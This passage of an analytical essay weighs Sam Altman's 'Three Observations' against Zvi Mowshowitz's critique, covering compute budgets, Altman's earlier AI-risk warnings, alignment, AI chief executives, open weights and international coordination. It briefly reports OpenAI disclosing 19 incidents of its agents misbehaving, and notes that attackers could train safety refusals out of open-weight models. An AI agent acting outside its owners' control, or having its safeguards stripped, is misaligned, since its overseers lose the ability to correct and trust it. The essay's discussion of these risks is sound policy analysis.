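For now, much of the benefit is going to the buyers of AI rather than the companies that make it. This fits Altman's comparison of AI to the transistor, whose makers most people never think about. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of the work. But these buyers are firms, and whether they pass the savings on to customers, raise wages or keep the money as profit depends on how much competition they face and how well their workers can bargain.

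### From cheap AI to shared gains

Altman suggests two ways to spread the gains, relentless price cuts and a "compute budget" for everyone. Lower prices help anyone who has some money, but they also let people with a lot of money buy much more. A budget would guarantee a minimum to people who have none. Neither would make access equal. Among firms on Ramp's platform, the top 1% by AI spending pay about $7,200 per employee each month, more than billions of people earn in a year.

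*Three Observations* leaves open how large the compute budget would be, who would pay for it, and whether people could sell their share. If they could, it would amount to a cash income, and many poor people would sensibly take the cash. Otherwise, someone who had lost a job would have a great deal of computation but no way to pay the rent.

Altman's promise for 2035 is that anyone should be able to direct as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. This looks like an extension of his rule that the price of AI falls tenfold each year. Over ten years, that is a ten-billion-fold fall, and there are about eight billion people, so a whole world's worth of AI thinking would cost slightly less in 2035 than one person's worth did in 2025.

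But this needs the price of the same level of performance to keep falling at the full rate for a decade, and Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows within two years. Ten years of 4.7-fold annual declines would make AI about five million times cheaper, which is still more than a thousand times short of the promise. Eight billion people using that much AI at once would also need enough new chips and power plants, and rising GPU rents suggest that supply is already tight. Billions of copies of one model are also not equivalent to billions of people, who know different things and make different mistakes.

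Mowshowitz raises his objection about atoms against a different forecast, that everyone may be able to outdo today's most impactful person. He is right about some of what today's most impactful people do. They command armies, run governments and build factories on several continents, and eight billion people cannot each do that on one planet. But the forecast isn't absurd for work that consists entirely of information. Everyone could have a proof, a program or a design that no one can produce today, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's.

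The same scarcity affects who benefits. If everyone can get an excellent factory design for a few dollars, having one is no longer an advantage, and whoever owns a suitable site with a power connection can charge more for the site. Altman's forecast that land prices will rise implies this. Cheap intelligence could therefore make nearly everyone better off in some ways while a larger share of income goes to the owners of land, energy and chips.

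Mowshowitz also asks what happens when people direct their geniuses to fight each other. In a contest, having a better AI than the opponent matters more than how good the AI is. If a tenant and a landlord both get brilliant legal help for a dollar, the tenant is much better off than with no lawyer at all, which supports Altman's case. But if the landlord can spend a thousand times as much, the tenant may still lose, and a fall in price that applies equally to both doesn't change that ratio. A compute budget would help the tenant more, provided the landlord could not buy extra.

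Mowshowitz then asks how many people "anyone" will include in 2035. The question is partly about survival and who is still in charge, but it is also a fair one about access. The price trends suggest that a very large number of people could afford AI at today's level by then, but not that everyone could afford the best models of 2035, which on recent trends will cost far more to run than today's best.

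Altman thinks the balance between capital and labour may need early intervention, but he names no measure beyond the compute budget. In the United States, the balance has shifted toward capital since the 1970s, as labour's share of national income has declined.

The decline in labour's share of income fits Altman's worry, but it began long before ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of what AI does to wages. A smaller share need not mean lower pay if the economy grows fast enough. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, if the data-centre boom raised profits faster than wages. A better test would compare pay and profits at firms that adopted AI early with those at similar firms that did not.

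## Safety, human control and the choice of policy

Mowshowitz accuses Altman of having once understood the danger of AI and now pretending not to. The first part is easy to check because Altman published his earlier view.

### What Altman said before

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post written before OpenAI existed, Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone. He considered it more likely that the machine would wipe people out through indifference than through malice, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without wishing the bacteria any harm. He wrote that surviving such a machine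 may not be possible.

In the second part of the post, he asked governments to regulate AI development and track companies' progress. He suggested that past a certain point developers might have to work on computers with no network connection. He agreed that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's problems, but did not think this was the default outcome. He also doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

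Altman did hold the view that Mowshowitz attributes to him, and *Three Observations* contains none of it. It is harder to show that Altman is pretending. Mowshowitz alludes to a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence and told Altman he may have meant the effect on jobs. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied about jobs and asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying beside him, then said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman answered that he most feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

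Blumenthal made the mistake, but Altman had two chances to correct it and didn't. Still, he wasn't hiding the danger altogether in 2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling superhuman AI and warned that failure might lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. In *OpenAI #16*, a post from April 2026, Mowshowitz discusses a New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put the real figure at 1% to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 but continued to do alignment research, and one of its researchers described the current alignment team as one of the company's largest and best supplied with computing power.

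Mowshowitz's own explanation in 2026 is that Altman talked about the risks when it was useful to him and played them down when it wasn't, although he thinks Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for business. This is a guess about motive, and Altman could also have changed his mind. In 2015 he was worried about programs that blindly pursue a fixed target, and by 2025 he was selling chatbots that mostly do what people ask. But if he had changed his mind about the greatest threat to humanity, he could be expected to explain why, and "Three Observations" doesn't include an explanation.

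### Two disputed sentences

Mowshowitz calls Altman a liar over one sentence: "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear." In the next sentence, which begins with "But", Altman says that public policy and collective opinion on how to integrate AGI into society matter a lot. He is contrasting technical problems, which he thinks are manageable, with social ones, which he thinks are unresolved. The only technical subject he has discussed by then is how to get more capable and cheaper models, so "the road" more naturally means the road to AGI.

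On that reading the sentence is misleading but not a lie. Alignment is a technical problem, and a reader who takes Altman's contrast at face value will conclude that no serious technical problem remains. Altman did not believe that. Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the safety issues still needed solving, "technically and societally". Mowshowitz's word would be about right if Altman had meant in February that the road to safe AGI was clear.

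OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since put the problem more strongly. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) quote him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This supports Mowshowitz's view of the state of the science, but it isn't evidence of what Altman meant.

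In the other disputed sentence, Altman concedes that there will probably be "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". Mowshowitz reads this as an announcement that OpenAI will put everyone at risk whether they like it or not. A commenter on his post took it to mean that models will refuse requests and that OpenAI will hold back its latest models and information about them. The commenter suspected that Altman wanted the public to blame safety for this rather than him.

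The grammar supports the commenter's reading. Altman puts the unpopular decisions in a clause that starts with "While", and the main clause says that the overall direction should be towards individual empowerment, so the unpopular decisions are exceptions to empowerment, or restrictions. "Limitations" would also be an odd name for a plan to proceed regardless. But nothing in the sentence supports the commenter's suspicion about blame.

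Mowshowitz has better evidence for his complaint elsewhere in the essay. Altman invites public opinion on how society should integrate AGI but never on whether companies should build it, which leaves out people who would rather not have it at all.

The word "safety" occurs twice in Altman's essay, once in the sentence above and once where he weighs it against individual empowerment. He does not say in either place whether people need to be kept safe from loss of control or from something else.

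### Empowerment or tyranny

Altman argues for empowerment because the only other likely path he sees is authoritarian control, which almost nobody wants. This argument fails if there is another path, or if empowerment leads somewhere just as bad. Mowshowitz thinks both are true. He thinks governments could agree on limits without becoming tyrannies, and that AI systems nobody controls are a likely outcome of empowerment.

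Altman was already making this argument when OpenAI was founded, so he did not invent it in 2025 to excuse his company. Elektor Magazine, in *OpenAI*, quotes him as saying at the founding that AI should be about individual empowerment and "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected a large number of AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the mass of decent people does now. That same year, he called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity, and he evidently thought that spreading AI widely was part of the answer.

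The blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered Altman with a parable. The world's elites, worried that one country might monopolize nuclear weapons, send every household instructions for a cheap bomb that destroys half the planet if anyone builds it slightly wrong. Within a week, both halves of the planet have been destroyed. Spreading a technology protects people against a monopolist, but it makes an accident more likely. The essay also criticizes Altman and his interviewer for talking about who will "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. The balance of power that Altman hoped for exists only if the AIs on the good side do what their owners want, which requires solving the alignment problem.

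In June 2025, Altman made alignment the first step and wide distribution the second. He defined alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure was the social media feed, which exploits short-term impulses to keep people scrolling. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected that the two steps conflict. An AI that acts on what humanity collectively wants cannot let its user direct it however they like. If users do have that freedom, somebody has to decide what happens when they want incompatible things. He also quoted the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was more worried that nobody would be able to give a superintelligence any goal at all. Altman's example does not illustrate that problem, because a feed serves the company that runs it.

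### Handing over decisions

Mowshowitz asks how anyone with an "unlimited genius" would still dare to decide anything important. His concern applies even if alignment succeeds, because people could stop making the decisions without the machines rebelling or anyone being forced. A manager who overrules an AI that is usually right will usually make things worse. Competitors who defer to theirs will pull ahead, and eventually the manager's own board will ask why the firm pays for advice and ignores it.

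He compares this with chess, where for a short time a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, until computers improved and the person added nothing. The comparison is limited because a chess program doesn't choose what counts as winning, so people could leave the moves to AI and still choose the aims. In business and politics, though, aims and methods are hard to separate. For example, an AI that decides which hospital to close also decides whose travel time matters.

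Altman has come close to endorsing the first steps. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that he should be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that he must mean only parts of the company, Altman said he meant all of it. He thought an AI would clearly do the job much better than him some day, and that this would be good for society. A human board could still dismiss an AI chief executive, but its members would understand the decisions they were judging less well than the AI did, and they would be reluctant to dismiss it if rival companies kept theirs.

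In November 2026 Altman publicly took the other side, saying that he wants people "to have the agency over the future" and that it is important to advocate for this (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The same article reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will and said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

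Altman's statement shows that he shares one of Mowshowitz's aims, but in it he doesn't answer the 2025 question of how people would keep their agency when it is profitable to give it up a little at a time. Castro distinguishes between machines governing people and machines doing more of people's work. Mowshowitz argues that machines that do enough of people's work end up governing them, and neither Altman nor Amodei has explained what would prevent that.

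### Assisting workers or replacing them

Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about jobs in the second part of his post, in reply to OpenAI's promise to build AI that complements workers. An invented example with two competing accounting firms illustrates the argument. An accountant who costs $60 an hour can complete ten tax returns an hour with an AI's help, at $6 each. The AI alone does a return for 50 cents, but its mistakes cost the firm another $8 on average, so both firms keep their accountants. Then a better model reduces the average cost of mistakes to $2. A firm that lets the AI work alone now pays $2.50 a return, while a firm that has promised to keep its accountants still pays $6 and must break its promise or lose its customers.

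OpenAI could refuse to sell AI to firms that would use it in place of accountants, but those firms would buy from someone else. It would also struggle to enforce the refusal, because the customer decides whether the same model assists a worker or replaces one. Mowshowitz notes that turning a model into an agent is among the first things many people do once they know how.

The argument is sound where customers care only about price and quality, and where a human worker no longer adds more value than they cost. Until then, complementing workers is good business, so no promise is necessary. In some jobs, people also want a human or the law requires one. A country can require a human judge or a licensed doctor on its own, because a foreign competitor cannot easily undercut a local court. It could not protect its programmers this way. Mowshowitz's claim that only international coordination would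 work is therefore too strong for some occupations, but it fits most of the knowledge work that Altman's essay is about.

### Open weights

Altman went further than his essay in a question session on Reddit, where he said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over releasing model weights. In August 2025, six months after Mowshowitz warned that doing so would endanger national security, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model performs nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models.

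A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it can do neither after releasing a model's weights, and that determined attackers could train the safety refusals away. It therefore tried to train a version of the larger model that was as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what an attacker might achieve. Even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk. In biology, existing open models already came close to matching it on most tests.

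Mowshowitz's reaction, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, was more measured than his warning. He thought OpenAI had tested the models about as responsibly as one could expect in practice. He cited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High risk but thought the release made the world safer on balance. Mowshowitz nevertheless called the release a huge mistake, mainly because Chinese developers could learn from the models and catch up. He also saw a ratchet in OpenAI's reasoning, since small increases in danger can add up to a large one if each company may release a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available.

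The release did not test Mowshowitz's February warning, which was about OpenAI's most capable models. Altman kept his word about opening up more, but only with models well behind the frontier. Mowshowitz worries about China, though he mocked Altman for implying that otherwise China wins. These positions are consistent if he wants an American lead to allow time to slow down, but a lead doesn't help with that if the leader never slows down.

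### Slowing down together

Gradual release is Altman's best reply to all of this, because it lets people find faults while they are still small. Events since then partly bear this out, since the public learned about failures and OpenAI reacted to them. Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after one incident.

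The same incidents show that OpenAI does not fully control systems much weaker than the ones it is trying to build, as Mowshowitz would have expected. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely. But people can only learn from mistakes they survive, and Mowshowitz compares some possible changes to decapitation, which nobody can adapt to. In 2015 Altman similarly worried that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". Releasing systems early helps much less if the jump from a manageable system to an unmanageable one happens inside a laboratory.

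Mowshowitz's alternative is international coordination, but he doesn't say in his reply how it would work. Somebody would have to inspect data centres in countries that want to keep them secret, and punish any that cheat. An authority strong enough to do this could abuse its power, so Altman's fear of concentrated power applies to Mowshowitz's proposal too. Mowshowitz ridicules the idea that all effective coordination means tyranny. He's right that it needn't, but he gives no design that would avoid it.

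Governments may also refuse to pause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause because China won't. Whether this follows depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and a loss of control at minus 2,000, whoever causes it. If its rival is already racing, joining in gives it an even chance of winning, worth 50. If joining raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss is 20, and racing is still worthwhile. If it raises the chance by five points, the expected loss is 100, and the government should stay out even though its rival carries on. In the first case, both countries would still gain from an enforceable agreement, since each would keep its even chance of leading without the extra risk. So people who disagree about pausing often disagree first about how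 likely a disaster is, which Altman's essay does not estimate.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy proposal that lists the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among the risks, an admission missing from Altman's essay. But the proposal would not slow AI development. Mowshowitz found that it offered mostly redistribution and did not address the consequences of creating minds more capable than our own. He welcomed its calls for incident reporting and for countries to share information about AI risks. Some critics he quotes dismissed the proposal as public relations because OpenAI's leaders were funding political campaigns against AI regulation. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who worked on it, accepted that the proposal was only words so far and that much more would have to follow.

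By September, OpenAI's leaders were asking governments and rivals for industry-wide restraint, which is close to what Mowshowitz had said they should do. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the people giving these warnings are still racing. That could be hypocrisy, or it could be what Mowshowitz's competition argument predicts for a company that would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

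The nearest thing to a diplomatic plan comes from Britain. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published "We need to draw a line in the sand", in which Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. This is a third path of the kind that Altman left out, proposed by an elected government. But no country has to accept it, and countries can easily promise to keep humans in control while nobody has defined control. The compact would answer Bessent only if the United States and China, both G20 members, joined and each could verify what the other was building.
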